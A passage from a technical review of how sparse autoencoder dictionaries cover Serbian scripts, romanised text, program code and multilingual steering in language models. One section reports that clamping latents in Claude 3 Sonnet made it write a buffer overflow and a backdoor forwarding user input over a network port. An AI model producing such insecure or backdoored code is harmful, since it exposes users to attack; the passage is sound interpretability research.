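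One explanation is the threshold problem described earlier, in which a latent has the right direction but its score on the rarer language is too low for it to fire. For Serbian this is only a hypothesis, because testing it would require the raw scores of the latents that failed to fire, and none of the studies in this section reports them.

The hypothesis is at least numerically plausible. Karne measured how far active latents were above their thresholds at layer 31. The median latent fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and 11.6% of firings were within 10% of the threshold. If every raw score fell by about 9%, those 11.6% would drop to zero, and a 40% fall would silence half of all firings. The Serbian miss rate at that layer was about 12 points above the English one, so a fairly small general weakening would be enough to produce the gap. Karne presents the measurement as evidence that active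 latents are really engaged, not as a test of this hypothesis, and it pools all the texts.

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, provide some indirect support. They took short English phrases on which the Gemma Scope latents for Gemma 2 2B fire strongly, machine-translated them into nine languages, and compared how strongly the latents fired on average. The latents fired about 26% less strongly in Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam than in the high-resource languages at layer 6, and about 20% less strongly at layer 25.

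These averages can't distinguish a latent that fires more weakly from one that fires on fewer phrases. If a latent fires at 10 on every Spanish phrase but only eight in ten Hindi phrases, its Hindi average is 8, the same as if it fired at 8 on all of them. Only the second pattern would be evidence of gradual weakening. The phrases also came from the latents' strongest English examples, and the translations are probably worse for Malayalam than for Spanish.

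Sin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to bring its activations on other languages closer to those on English. Average firing strength in Malayalam rose by about 88% at layer 20, but accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rose by only 1.44 percentage points. Firing strength can evidently increase a lot without the model performing much better in the language.

Karne points out that a more general latent may also fire in place of the expected one, such as a latent for animals instead of one for mice. A more specific latent could also take over, as in the absorption described earlier. In either case, the dictionary would still record something about the content, but someone watching only the original latent would miss it. To distinguish these explanations, someone could check the original latent's raw score, the latents that fired instead, and the reconstruction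 error on each missed sentence. A raw score just under the threshold would support the threshold explanation, and lowering the threshold for Serbian might then make the latent fire.

### Romanised text and Serbian

The high overlap between the Serbian scripts seems to contradict Verma and colleagues, who found that romanising a non-Latin language selects largely different latents. They measured an overlap between native and romanised text of about 0.11 in Llama 3.2 1B and about 0.25 in Llama 3 8B. Even removing the accent marks from romanised text left little overlap with the accented version.

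Most of the difference comes from which latents each study counts. Karne counts every latent that fires on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues count only those that pass the SAE-LAPE filter, meaning they fire in nearly every passage of some language. A latent for mice or musical instruments can't pass, so the filter removes the latents most likely to fire on the same sentence in another script.

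Suppose 20 latents fire on a Hindi sentence, of which 14 respond to its content and 6 mark the text as Hindi. After romanisation, the same 14 fire, but 6 different latents replace the others. The two versions then share 14 of 26 distinct latents, an overlap of 0.54, but none of the latents that mark the language. Both studies could therefore be right about the same model.

The texts and models also differ. People rarely write Hindi the way an automatic converter romanises it, whereas Serbian is ordinarily written in Latin script as well as Cyrillic. Verma and colleagues did most of their analysis on models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, and the March study shows that overlap between scripts increases with model size. For Llama 3.2 1B, Verma and colleagues used EleutherAI's dictionaries, which Andrylie and colleagues report were trained almost entirely on five European languages. Those dictionaries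 therefore had little chance to learn latents for Hindi or Japanese in any script.

But the dictionaries can't be the whole explanation, because Verma and colleagues found similarly low overlap between the model's own neurons, without using a dictionary. Llama 3 8B also translated romanised Russian into English almost as well as Cyrillic, scoring 0.67 and 0.75 respectively, where higher is better. Romanising the text lowered the score more for Hindi, from 0.72 to 0.42, and for Japanese, from 0.67 to 0.14. Russian is the most useful of these cases because the model lost little of the meaning even though the overlap between its language-associated units stayed low.

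Verma and colleagues' evidence suggests that the units which mark a language are mostly tied to its script. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that models process different scripts through disjoint spaces. Among the units they selected, those that appeared for both native and romanised text best predicted a language's grammar and family. Units that don't depend on the script therefore seem to carry more general information, but their filter for selecting units leaves few of these to study.

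### The model or the dictionary

Karne attributes the misses to how often the model saw each form of a meaning in training. The miss rates do rise as the estimated amount of web text falls, from English through Russian and Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic. The rise from Serbian Latin to Serbian Cyrillic fits this explanation only if Cyrillic is the rarer script, whereas the March study had assumed that people use the two about equally. Rarity in the dictionary's training text could also explain the order, because that text has the same distribution as the model's.

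Tokenization could also contribute, because the Gemma tokenizer splits Serbian Cyrillic into about 2.3 tokens per word, compared with 2.0 for Serbian Latin, 1.9 for Russian and 1.2 for English. Across the 300 sentences, the difference in token counts between the two Serbian scripts explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. Karne didn't repeat the check for the miss rates. But tokenization alone doesn't explain why the latents missed Serbian Latin 25.6% of the time at layer 53 and Russian only 15.4%, since the two have nearly the same number of tokens per word.

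Two results suggest that the model causes the misses. The first is that larger models had lower miss rates in Serbian. With Gemini's labels and at a similar relative depth, the Serbian miss rate was 54% in Gemma 3 1B, 33% in Gemma 3 12B and about 26% in Gemma 3 27B, though the 1B figure is uncertain, with an interval from 43% to 67%. The rate for English paraphrases was between 6% and 10% in all three. The dictionaries had the same width and similar training text, so the improvement probably comes from larger models representing Serbian more similarly to English.

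In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) studied scripts without using a sparse dictionary. They ran 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic through Llama-3.1-8B, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the two apart. Accuracy rose from near chance in the early layers to almost perfect in the later ones, and the average activations for the two scripts became less alike. The model therefore separates scripts more in later layers regardless of the text used to train a dictionary, which fits the widening gap between Serbian Latin and Cyrillic.

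Gurgurov and colleagues also found a few attention heads in the later layers that largely determine whether the model writes in a non-Latin script. When they copied the activity of five such heads from a run on Hindi in its usual Devanagari script into a run on romanised Hindi, and kept copying throughout the output, the model wrote in Devanagari every time. This agrees with Qian and Scherrer's finding that models settle on most target languages only in the later layers.

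A latent can still fire on a sentence in both scripts even as the representations of the two versions move further apart. If the model adds a script signal at right angles to the direction for mice, the score of the mice latent stays the same. It would fall only if the mice signal also weakened or changed direction.

The linear probe suggested earlier could separate the two causes. A researcher would train it on the English activations to detect one of the labelled concepts, then run it on the Serbian Cyrillic sentences that the latent missed. Karne has released the sentences and code, so this would require no new dictionary training.

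## Code in the training text and latents for programming concepts

A dictionary trained mostly on English prose might also cover program code badly. Unlike Serbian, code is plentiful online and in many pretraining sets, and language models have usually learned a good deal about it. Coverage therefore depends mainly on whether the people who trained the dictionary included code in its training text.

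### How code differs from prose

Programming languages have fixed grammars, so at many points in a program only a few tokens can come next. The same brackets, indentation and keywords recur often, so even a modest share of code gives a dictionary many chances to learn latents for syntax. If code made up 5% of the training tokens and closing brackets made up 3% of code tokens, a latent for closing brackets in code would fire about once in 670 tokens of the whole mixture, which is often enough for even a narrow dictionary to include it.

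Identifiers, the names that programmers give to variables and functions, are harder for a dictionary to cover. Many are English words, such as "left" or "add", but their meaning depends on the program. A function named "bar" adds numbers if its definition adds numbers. A name may also appear fifty times in one file and nowhere else, so a dictionary can't have a latent for each one. Latents that help on code must respond to what a name does in the program.

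Other concepts seldom come up in ordinary prose. A variable's scope is the part of the program in which its name has a meaning. A value's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a whole number or a piece of text, and it limits what the program can do with the value. A misspelling such as "rihgt" in a program, unlike one in a letter, is usually an undefined name that stops the program. Programming tutorials discuss such errors in prose, but a model may represent a paragraph about undefined variables differently from a program that contains one.

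Truncation lengths that suit prose can also work poorly for code. He and colleagues truncated every document to 1,024 tokens for Llama Scope. Source files often open with a licence notice and a list of imported libraries, so the training text probably included many of these but little code from deep inside long files, where a function may call another defined thousands of tokens earlier.

### The code latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

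Templeton and colleagues used code to test latents for more sophisticated concepts, because code allows precise statements about whether something is correct or what type it has. Their most thorough example is a latent for code errors. It fired almost continuously on a Python function that defined "right" but then used "rihgt". It fired on the same mistake in C and in Scheme, whose notation is very different from Python's, but not on typos in English prose, such as "turn rihgt" in walking directions. It also fired on a division by zero and on a request to repeat a message −1 times. Elsewhere in the data, the errors it fired on included array overflows and attempts to add text to a number.

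The table sets out what they report for this latent and the others. A dash means that they describe no such test.

| Latent | Programming languages | English prose | Images | Effect of clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code errors | Fires in Python, C and Scheme | Silent on typos | – | Invents or ignores errors (Python) |
| Functions that add | Python examples only | – | – | Treats multiplication as addition (Python) |
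| Python syntax elements | Some fire on Java, not on Haskell | – | – | – |
| Type signatures | – | – | – | – |
| Unsafe code | – | Fires on discussion of vulnerabilities | Fires on people bypassing security measures | Writes a buffer overflow (C) |
| Backdoors | – | Fires on discussion of backdoors | Fires on hidden cameras and keylogger adverts | Writes a backdoor |

A function's type signature gives the types of its inputs and output. Templeton and colleagues mention latents for type signatures only as an example of the variety they found.

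The evidence that the error latent works across languages is good but narrow, because the examples in all three languages contained the same kind of bug, a misspelt variable. A useful control would be a function that spells the name "rihgt" in both its definition and its use. That program runs correctly, so an error latent should not activate on it. Templeton and colleagues don't claim that this latent covers every error, and they suspect that many latents represent different kinds of error.

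The syntax latents seem to transfer less well to dissimilar programming languages. Templeton and colleagues suggest that abstract latents are more likely to span many programming languages, but the error latent was the only concrete example they had found. They also chose the syntax latents mainly because those latents fire on Python, so some of the poor transfer to Haskell comes from that choice. A search that started from Haskell programs might have found different latents.

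The addition latent shows that such a latent can respond to what code does, not just to words like "add". It fired on the name "bar" when the program defined "bar" as adding two numbers, but not when "bar" multiplied them. It also fired when "bar" called another function that did the adding.

### Clamping the code latents

Clamping means forcing a latent to a chosen strength while the model runs. With the error latent at three times its highest recorded strength, Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a correct Python function with an invented error message. At −5 times that maximum, the model ignored a real bug and gave the result the function would have returned without it. When the prompt also ended with the marker for a new line of Python, the model rewrote the function correctly, though Templeton and colleagues warn that this rewriting depends on the details of the prompt.

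Forcing the addition latent to five times its maximum made the model claim that a function returning 1 × 2 would output 3, and explain that the function returns a sum.

The test of the unsafe-code latent used a short C program that copies text. Text in C ends with a hidden extra character, so a copy needs one more byte of memory than the visible letters. Claude 3 Sonnet normally reserved the extra byte and released the memory afterwards. With the latent at five times its maximum, it did neither, and without the extra byte the copy ran past the end of its memory, a common security flaw called a buffer overflow. Clamping the backdoor latent made the model write a program that opened a network port and sent the user's input through it.

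These results show that the latents' directions can influence what the model writes, but not how much the latents contribute at ordinary strengths. A latent never takes a negative strength by itself, because the encoder sets every negative score to zero. Each published demonstration with visible code used a single programming language. Clamping the error latent on a Scheme program would have tested whether its effect on the model, like its firing, carries over to other languages.

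None of this evidence shows how often a latent fails to fire when its concept is present. Templeton and colleagues found this hard to measure because unbiased examples of a concept are hard to generate. That obstacle is smaller for code, because a researcher can insert the same bug into thousands of correct programs and run each one to confirm that it fails.

### Detecting bugs in Java

Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, used latents as inputs to a bug detector. They used existing dictionaries for two small models, GPT-2 Small (24,576 latents per dictionary) and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters (16,384 latents, from Gemma Scope), without changing the models or the dictionaries. Their data were pairs of Java functions, one buggy and one fixed.

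For each latent j they averaged the change in strength between the two versions of a function, over the p pairs in the training data:

Δ_j = (1/p) Σ |strength on the buggy version − strength on the fixed version|

They kept the latents with the largest Δ_j and trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to label functions as buggy or fixed. The forest learns from labelled pairs, although the paper's abstract describes this as detection without task-specific supervision.

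They trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bugs found.

| Dataset | Function pairs | Pairs in the test set | Best F1 from latents | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub-Bug Java (bugs from 2023 commits) | 90 | about 18 | 0.89 | Gemma |
| Defects4J (bugs from 17 open-source projects) | 488 | about 98 | 0.76 | GPT-2 Small |
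| HumanEval (bugs inserted artificially) | 162 | about 32 | 0.67 | Gemma |

Melo and colleagues compared the latents with three neural networks that they fine-tuned on the same task, one of them built for code, and with simpler classifiers that used weighted token counts. They report that the latents did better than these baselines, whose scores they give only in a chart.

Half of the functions in each dataset are buggy, so a detector that called every function buggy would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. The best score on HumanEval is also 0.67. The 0.89 comes from about 36 functions and is the best result from many combinations of layer and number of latents. The paper describes no separate data for choosing among them, so some of the lead may be due to chance.

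The selection formula also favours latents that react to edits in general, because it ignores the direction of the change. If a latent rises from 2 to 5 when one function is fixed and falls from 5 to 2 when another is fixed, its Δ_j is 3, but its strength does not indicate which version has the bug. One of the two example latents responds to conditional statements and comes from Gemma's first layer, where the model has done little processing. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect superficial patterns in the text, citing a finding by Heap and co-workers that dictionaries trained on models with random weights can have latents that look about as interpretable as those from trained models.

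They also didn't train the same random forest on the raw activations, which is the comparison that matters most for coverage. It would show whether the dictionaries lose information about bugs that the activations contain for these functions. Since all the data are Java, the scores don't show whether the latents would find the same bugs in another language.

### Code correctness

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) separates latent directions that predict incorrect programs from those that steer the model toward correct code. The predictive directions reached an F1 of 0.821. Steering fixed 4.04% of incorrect programs but corrupted 14.66% of correct ones. Both kinds of direction came from the base model and still worked after instruction tuning.

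Whether an F1 of 0.821 is impressive depends on how many of the programs were wrong. If a share q is wrong, predicting that every program is wrong gives an F1 of 2q/(1 + q), which reaches 0.82 when q is about 0.7. The steering result is discouraging on any reading. If the two percentages refer to programs that were originally wrong and originally right, constant steering would help only where wrong programs outnumbered right ones by more than 3.6 to 1. The paper proposes steering only when the predictors flag a program as wrong, which would spare most of the correct programs.

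### Reconstruction quality by type of text

Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on several parts of The Pile, measuring how much worse the Gemma 2 models predict text when a dictionary's reconstruction of an activation replaces the original. They used dictionaries of about 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B. Predictions worsened least on DeepMind mathematics, a set of generated exercises, and most on Europarl, a multilingual collection of texts from the European Parliament.

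They attribute the first result to the exercises being formulaic, and the second to the dictionaries' training text, which they believe was mostly English. This is the closest they come to describing the training mixture. Most of Europarl's languages have far more text online than Swahili, so a dictionary that does poorly on them will probably do no better on Swahili.

They plot the values and don't discuss code. The Pile includes a section of GitHub code, and if they tested that section, its result lies between the two extremes. He and colleagues evaluated Llama Scope on 50 million tokens drawn from the same mixture as the training text, and their main results don't separate code or non-English text. SlimPajama keeps its GitHub part separate, so anyone can run the released dictionaries on that part alone. Brinkmann and colleagues' loss-recovered scores cover only natural languages.

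A good average on code would still be weak evidence of coverage, because so much of code is predictable. Suppose the rebuilt activation raises the loss by 0.05 on the 90% of code tokens that are routine syntax and by 1.0 on the 10% where the prediction depends on what a variable refers to. The average increase is 0.145, which looks better than an increase of 0.2 on every token of prose, but the dictionary fails on the tokens that would matter for finding a bug. The same objection applies to the good result on mathematics.

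### Dictionaries with and without code

The direct way to measure the effect of code in the training text is to train two dictionaries of the same width on one model and the same number of tokens, with prose replacing the code in one of them. The closest experiments changed the subject of the text instead. Anthropic used bioweapons text, Muhamed and colleagues used physics papers, and both improved coverage of their subject. Adding code should likewise improve coverage of programming concepts.

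Training a dictionary without code would probably affect some latents in Claude 3 Sonnet more than others. The error latent does not fire on misspelt English, so a dictionary trained on prose alone would have little to learn it from, unless the latent also fires on prose about bugs. The unsafe-code latent fires on vulnerable code, discussion of vulnerabilities and photographs, so the model evidently uses much the same direction for all of them. A dictionary trained only on prose about security might therefore learn a latent that also fires on insecure programs, just as a latent learned from English can fire on Greek, though it might not fire strongly enough to pass its threshold.

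Nearly all text collections contain some code, because web tutorials and forum posts include snippets. A dictionary trained on web prose may therefore have latents for brackets and common keywords but lack one for a rarer kind of coding error.

### Code compared with low-resource languages

Code makes up a much larger share of many training sets than any low-resource language does, but individual programming languages can be as scarce as Swahili. The table applies the rule of thumb from Templeton and colleagues to a dictionary with 100,000 live latents, using shares invented for illustration.

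| Text in which the concept occurs | Share of training tokens | Rate needed for an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Any programming language | 5% | 1 in 5,000 code tokens |
| One little-used programming language | 0.05% | 1 in 50 tokens of that language |
| Swahili | 0.01% | 1 in 10 Swahili tokens |
| Code, in a mixture without any | 0 | No rate is enough |

An undefined variable is the same mistake in Python and in C, so if the model represents it the same way across languages, examples from every programming language add to the concept's frequency. Only Haskell code adds to the frequency of a construct peculiar to Haskell, so the dictionary may lack a latent for it. The limited transfer of the Python syntax latents suggests that this risk is real.

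Missing latents are much easier to fix for code than for a language like Swahili, because large collections of programs already exist and a developer can add them to the training text. When a dictionary lacks latents for code, the cause is usually the choice of corpus, whereas for Swahili the cause could just as well be that the model hasn't learned the language.

Misses are also easier to measure in code. Renaming every variable in a program changes many of its tokens but not what it computes, much as Serbian text can switch scripts and keep the same words. Counting how often the error latent stops firing after such a change would give a miss rate unaffected by translation errors. Automatically translating programs into other programming languages would extend the test, and running both versions would show whether they behave alike.

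Adding more natural languages to the training text can displace code entirely. The EleutherAI dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B were trained on a sample whose five listed languages add up to 100%, with no share listed for code. The Tiny Aya dictionaries drew their text from a web corpus organised by natural language. Both sets may well contain some code latents learned from snippets on web pages, but a team that wants one dictionary to cover both threats in Swahili and insecure programs would have to reserve a share of the training tokens for code.

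## What changes when the dictionary is trained on many languages

Most comparisons between released dictionaries can't isolate the effect of training language. Llama Scope and Gemma Scope differ in language model, training text, sparsity method and training length, and any of these could explain a gap between them on Japanese or Serbian. An experiment that isolates the effect would need to change only the languages in the dictionary's training text, the reverse of what Harrasse and colleagues did.

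### Matched dictionaries for Llama and Gemma

*Multilingual Steering by Design* comes closest to a clean test. Its team, based mainly at Saarland University, trained two sets of JumpReLU dictionaries for each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B. One set was trained only on English Wikipedia, and the other on Wikipedia in 21 languages in equal shares. For each model, the two sets had the same width, optimiser settings and number of training steps. Most of the 21 languages have plenty of text online, but they also include Maltese, Afrikaans and Tibetan, which have less. Serbian and Swahili were not included.

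It is unclear how much text the dictionaries were trained on. The main text gives 2.1 billion tokens per set, but the appendix gives 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens, which took about three hours on one H100 GPU. The larger figure may be the size of the collection the team assembled, in which case each run used about 6% of it.

The two sets still had equal amounts of text, so the comparison between them is fair. But the training description does not mention shuffling, and the full collection has 100 million tokens per language, so a run that read one language after another would have covered little more than the first. If the text was well mixed, each language had about 5.9 million tokens.

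Even 2.1 billion tokens would not have produced good coverage of rare concepts at these widths. The Llama dictionaries have about 33,000 latents. If the training data is split into 21 equal shares, Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that a concept found in only one language must appear about once in every 1,560 of that language's tokens to have an even chance of getting a latent, and few idioms are that common.

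### How the dictionary enters the steering vector

The team compared the dictionaries by steering, which means changing activations to make the model write in a chosen language. For each language, they averaged the latents' firing strengths over its tokens and subtracted the average over the other languages:

w = (mean of f(x) in the target language) − (mean of f(x) in the other languages)

While the model writes, they encode each activation x, add αw to the firing strengths, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. The decoder only multiplies and adds, so most of these steps cancel:

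x′ = x + α W_dec w

The vector W_dec w is the average reconstructed activation in the target language minus the average in the others. The dictionary therefore affects the outcome only through how well it preserves the average difference between languages. A perfect dictionary would give the same vector as subtracting the averages of the raw activations, which doesn't require a dictionary. The results tables don't include that raw vector, so they don't show whether the dictionaries helped.

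The team set α to 5 for Llama and 100 for Gemma, for all layers, languages and dictionaries. In the formula above, an α of 1 adds the whole average difference between languages, so the Gemma setting is extremely strong unless the team also rescaled the vector and left that step out of the formula.

### Multilinguality and separability

To choose a layer for steering, the team computed a contrast vector for each language (its average minus the average of the others) and the correlation between every pair of these vectors. This gives a 21 × 21 table of correlations, whose eigenvalues λ measure how much of the pattern lies along each of 21 independent directions. The two scores are

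multilinguality = λ_max / Σ λ

separability = 1 − multilinguality

Each of the 21 vectors has a correlation of 1 with itself, so the eigenvalues add up to 21. If the largest is 10.5, both scores are 0.5. The team looks for layers where the scores cross at this value, on the theory that steering needs both shared structure that supports fluent text and differences that distinguish the languages. In the raw activations, the scores cross near layer 15 in Llama and near layers 14 and 23 in Gemma.

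"Multilinguality" is a misleading name for the first score, which is high when the 21 contrast vectors lie along a single line, with some pointing in each direction. Because each vector subtracts the other languages, their suitably weighted sum is zero, so they cannot all point the same way. Suppose a dictionary's only language-sensitive latent fires on anything that isn't English. The English vector then points one way along that latent, and the other 20 point the opposite way. The largest eigenvalue is 21, so multilinguality is 1 and separability is 0, although the dictionary can only distinguish English from everything else.

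Low separability is the more useful warning. It means the dictionary's latents carry little information about which non-English language a text is in.

### Translation and summarisation

In the translation test, the prompt asks in one language for a translation of an English sentence from FLORES-200, while the steering vector pushes the model toward a different language. Results are averaged over all 380 pairs of the 20 non-English languages. The fastText classifier identifies the language of the output, and COMET, a neural metric, scores how well the translation preserves the meaning. The summarisation test uses 108 English documents and five languages (Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish), and scores meaning with a metric called LaSE.

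Each cell below gives the percentage of outputs in the intended language, followed by the meaning score (COMET for translation, LaSE for summaries). The table shows the layers the team highlights as balance points.

| Task | Model and layer | 21-language dictionary | English-only dictionary | Public suite (Gemma Scope or Llama Scope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Gemma, 14 | 54.4 / 73.6 | 52.2 / 73.2 | 45.0 / 61.8 |
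| Translation | Gemma, 23 | 24.3 / 58.2 | 21.7 / 55.3 | 25.3 / 44.2 |
| Translation | Llama, 13 | 58.2 / 66.3 | 62.1 / 60.4 | 0.5 / 9.7 |
| Translation | Llama, 15 | 57.0 / 73.3 | 60.9 / 71.6 | 0.1 / 2.7 |
| Summaries | Gemma, 14 | 48.3 / 16.6 | 42.9 / 15.8 | 57.7 / 18.5 |
| Summaries | Gemma, 23 | 11.8 / 12.4 | 10.8 / 11.3 | 21.4 / 11.5 |
| Summaries | Llama, 13 | 66.3 / 24.9 | 59.3 / 27.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
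| Summaries | Llama, 15 | 30.5 / 30.5 | 44.5 / 27.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

On Gemma, the 21-language dictionaries were slightly better than the English-only ones in every row. On Llama, they produced better translations by COMET, but about 4 points fewer were in the intended language. Their Llama summaries at layer 13 were in the intended language more often but had a lower meaning score, while those at layer 15 were in the intended language much less often but had a higher meaning score. The paper's conclusion that multilingual dictionaries "consistently outperform" English-only ones on both language and quality doesn't hold for Llama.

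The added languages also contribute little to the 21-language dictionary's advantage over Gemma Scope in translation. At layer 14, the 21-language dictionary beat Gemma Scope by 11.8 COMET points, and the English-only dictionary beat it by 11.4. At layer 6, the team's own dictionaries failed completely, while Gemma Scope put 74% of translations and 99% of summaries in the intended language, though with a COMET score of only 50.

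### Llama Scope's poor separability

Steering with Llama Scope failed at every layer tested. The team traced this to the separability between languages, which was lower in Llama Scope's latents than in the raw activations at every layer. A dictionary can lose information that separates languages because it keeps only what its latents capture. If Korean, Hindi and Turkish text all activate the same few latents for foreign-looking text, and what distinguishes the three languages ends up in the reconstruction error, their average latent activations will look alike even though their raw activations differ.

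*Multilingual Steering by Design* attributes the weakness to both English-heavy training text and the dictionary's design. A dictionary trained mostly on English could well behave this way, but the paper's own results show that the text isn't the whole explanation. Its English-only dictionaries, trained on the same model, steered about 62% of translations into the intended language at layer 13, compared with 0.5% for Llama Scope.

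Llama Scope also enforces sparsity differently. Qian and Scherrer found large reconstruction errors in Llama Scope on the last token of translation prompts, but an independent test on ordinary Russian text, described below, found much better reconstruction.

The failed translations suggest another possible cause. When steering fails only because the model writes in the wrong language, the text usually still shares some names and numbers with the reference. At the last layers tested, the team's own dictionaries put almost no translations in the intended language but still scored between 2 and 12 on SpBLEU, which measures overlap in wording. Llama Scope scored at most 0.02 at every layer, so its steering probably broke the text altogether. This could happen if its latents and the activations differ in scale, or if α is too large. Trying several values of α would be an easy check.

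### Dictionaries trained twice on the same text

Two dictionaries can differ even when trained on the same text, which matters for interpreting the small differences between the team's two sets. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. With dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other.

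To find counterparts, an algorithm paired every latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity of the pairs. It ran once on the encoder's weights and once on the decoder's directions. A pair counted as a match only if both runs produced it with a cosine of at least 0.7. On a much smaller model, Pythia 160M, 42% of about 33,000 latents matched. About 35% of the latents in one of these dictionaries had no counterpart in any of eight others.

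Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. Wider dictionaries agreed less, and longer training made them agree more. TopK dictionaries agreed less than those trained with a penalty on total firing strength. Many unmatched latents had clear meanings, so they weren't all noise. The latents that fired least often were the most likely to have no counterpart. This matters for low-resource languages because a latent for a Maltese idiom would be one of these rarely firing latents. If a multilingual dictionary has such a latent and an English-only one doesn't, a second multilingual dictionary might not have it either.

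Any comparison of training mixtures needs several seeds for each mixture, because dictionaries trained on the same data can also differ. If an English-only and a multilingual dictionary for Llama shared 25% of their latents, but two English-only dictionaries with different seeds shared 30%, only 5 points of the difference could be due to the mixture. *Multilingual Steering by Design* reports no repeats with different seeds, so its gains of a point or two may be due to chance.

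The baseline can also depend on the training text. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of dictionaries that differed only in seed. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents matched when the dictionaries were trained on text the model had generated, but only 13% matched when they were trained on FLAN, a set of instruction-following examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share was between 9% and 11% for all three texts tested, well below Paulo and Belrose's 30%. This may be partly because Cho and colleagues trained on only 150 million tokens.

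Agreement between Gemma Scope dictionaries may come partly from their common starting weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the suite started from the same seed.

### A small extra dictionary for each language

Instead of replacing an English-heavy dictionary, a developer can add to it. Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, keep the existing dictionary fixed and train a second, much smaller one on the missing kind of text. The second dictionary reads the same activation x but learns to predict the first one's error, e = x − x̂. Its prediction ê is then added to the original reconstruction:

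x ≈ x̂ + ê

A dictionary was first trained on activations from the 24th layer of Qwen-2.5-7B, using English educational web pages. An extra dictionary of 1,024 latents, with five firing per token on average, was then trained on one billion tokens from each additional language. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the dictionaries reproduce.

| Language | Explained variance, original | With extra dictionary | L0, original | L0, with extra |
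|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 0.348 | 0.695 | 58 | 63 |
| Russian | 0.455 | 0.725 | 57 | 62 |
| Polish | 0.510 | 0.748 | 52 | 57 |
| Portuguese | 0.532 | 0.735 | 54 | 59 |
| Italian | 0.543 | 0.742 | 53 | 58 |
| German | 0.559 | 0.733 | 52 | 57 |
| Dutch | 0.568 | 0.744 | 48 | 53 |

The original dictionary scored 0.719 on English web text, so the extra latents brought most of these languages up to the English level or slightly above it. Adding the Russian dictionary did not change the English score, because the Russian latents rarely fired on English.

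This is strong evidence that an English-trained dictionary can miss things the model represents well. The model didn't change, so the information about Russian must already have been in its activations. The poor reconstruction also made the model worse at predicting Russian text. Its prediction loss on Russian was 4.7 when the original dictionary's reconstruction replaced the real activations, and adding the extra dictionary lowered it to 2.1.

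The same experiment with Llama Scope gave a much smaller gain. Its layer 24 dictionary scored 0.657 on Russian, almost as high as its 0.672 on general text, and adding latents raised the Russian score to 0.713. The dictionary evidently reconstructs ordinary Russian text fairly well at this layer, whatever caused steering with it to fail. Its starting score isn't directly comparable with the one in the earlier experiment, because the models differ too.

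Higher explained variance doesn't mean that the added latents represent rare concepts. If five of 1,024 latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on about one token in 205. The names of common things, grammatical endings and signs of the script appear that often, but most idioms and slurs are rarer. Koriagin and colleagues found that labels for the chemistry version of their extra dictionary were more accurate than labels for a sample of the original latents, but they published no interpretability scores for any language.

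### Other ways to adapt an existing dictionary

Koriagin and colleagues also compared their method with three alternatives, each trained on the same one billion Russian tokens. Extending the dictionary adds 1,024 new latents and trains only those. Stitching fine-tunes the whole dictionary, then copies the 1,024 latents that changed most back into the original. Full fine-tuning continues training every latent on Russian.

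| Method | Explained variance on Russian | Explained variance on English | L0 on Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.455 | 0.719 | 57 |
| Extra dictionary | 0.725 | 0.719 | 62 |
| Extending | 0.741 | 0.708 | 71 |
| Stitching | 0.505 | 0.702 | 60 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.829 | 0.517 | 50 |

Full fine-tuning reconstructed Russian best but made reconstruction of English much worse. Someone who needs a dictionary only for Russian might accept that, but would need to check any labels written for the old latents, because fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to. The extra dictionary leaves the old latents and their labels intact.

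Extra dictionaries can also be combined. With the Russian, chemistry and UN-debate dictionaries all active, explained variance was 0.714 on Russian and 0.713 on English, only slightly below the results with the Russian dictionary alone. Covering 60 languages this way would take 60 extra dictionaries, or about 61,000 latents, and it is unknown whether the small losses would grow. Related languages, such as Russian and Polish, were close together on a two-dimensional map of the latents' directions. One extra dictionary per language family might therefore be enough, though nobody has tried it.

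The main obstacle for low-resource languages is a shortage of text. Koriagin and colleagues warn that extra dictionaries trained on fewer than 100 million tokens can lower explained variance on general text by up to 31%, and that this interference becomes minimal only after about 200 million. Even the smallest of the languages they tried has far more text online than Swahili or Maltese. Repeating a small corpus many times would supply enough tokens without adding concepts.

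Muhamed and colleagues needed much less text for their physics dictionary. They used a sample of about 9,200 tokens to retrieve 13.9 million training tokens from a general web corpus, and their experiments took under 12 hours on four A6000 graphics processors. Searching by meaning worked better than by keyword, especially on physics text in a format the dictionary hadn't seen. Training repeatedly on the original sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on the unseen format, and reusing a small Swahili corpus this way may cause the same problem.

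The same recipe could start from a few pages of Swahili, but the general corpus must contain enough Swahili to retrieve. The search tool would also need to work well in Swahili, or it might return passages that are only superficially similar. Because this kind of fine-tuning adds no latents, the existing ones must learn the new concepts, which could also reduce coverage elsewhere, as it did for Russian.

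### Text that matches the model's own training data

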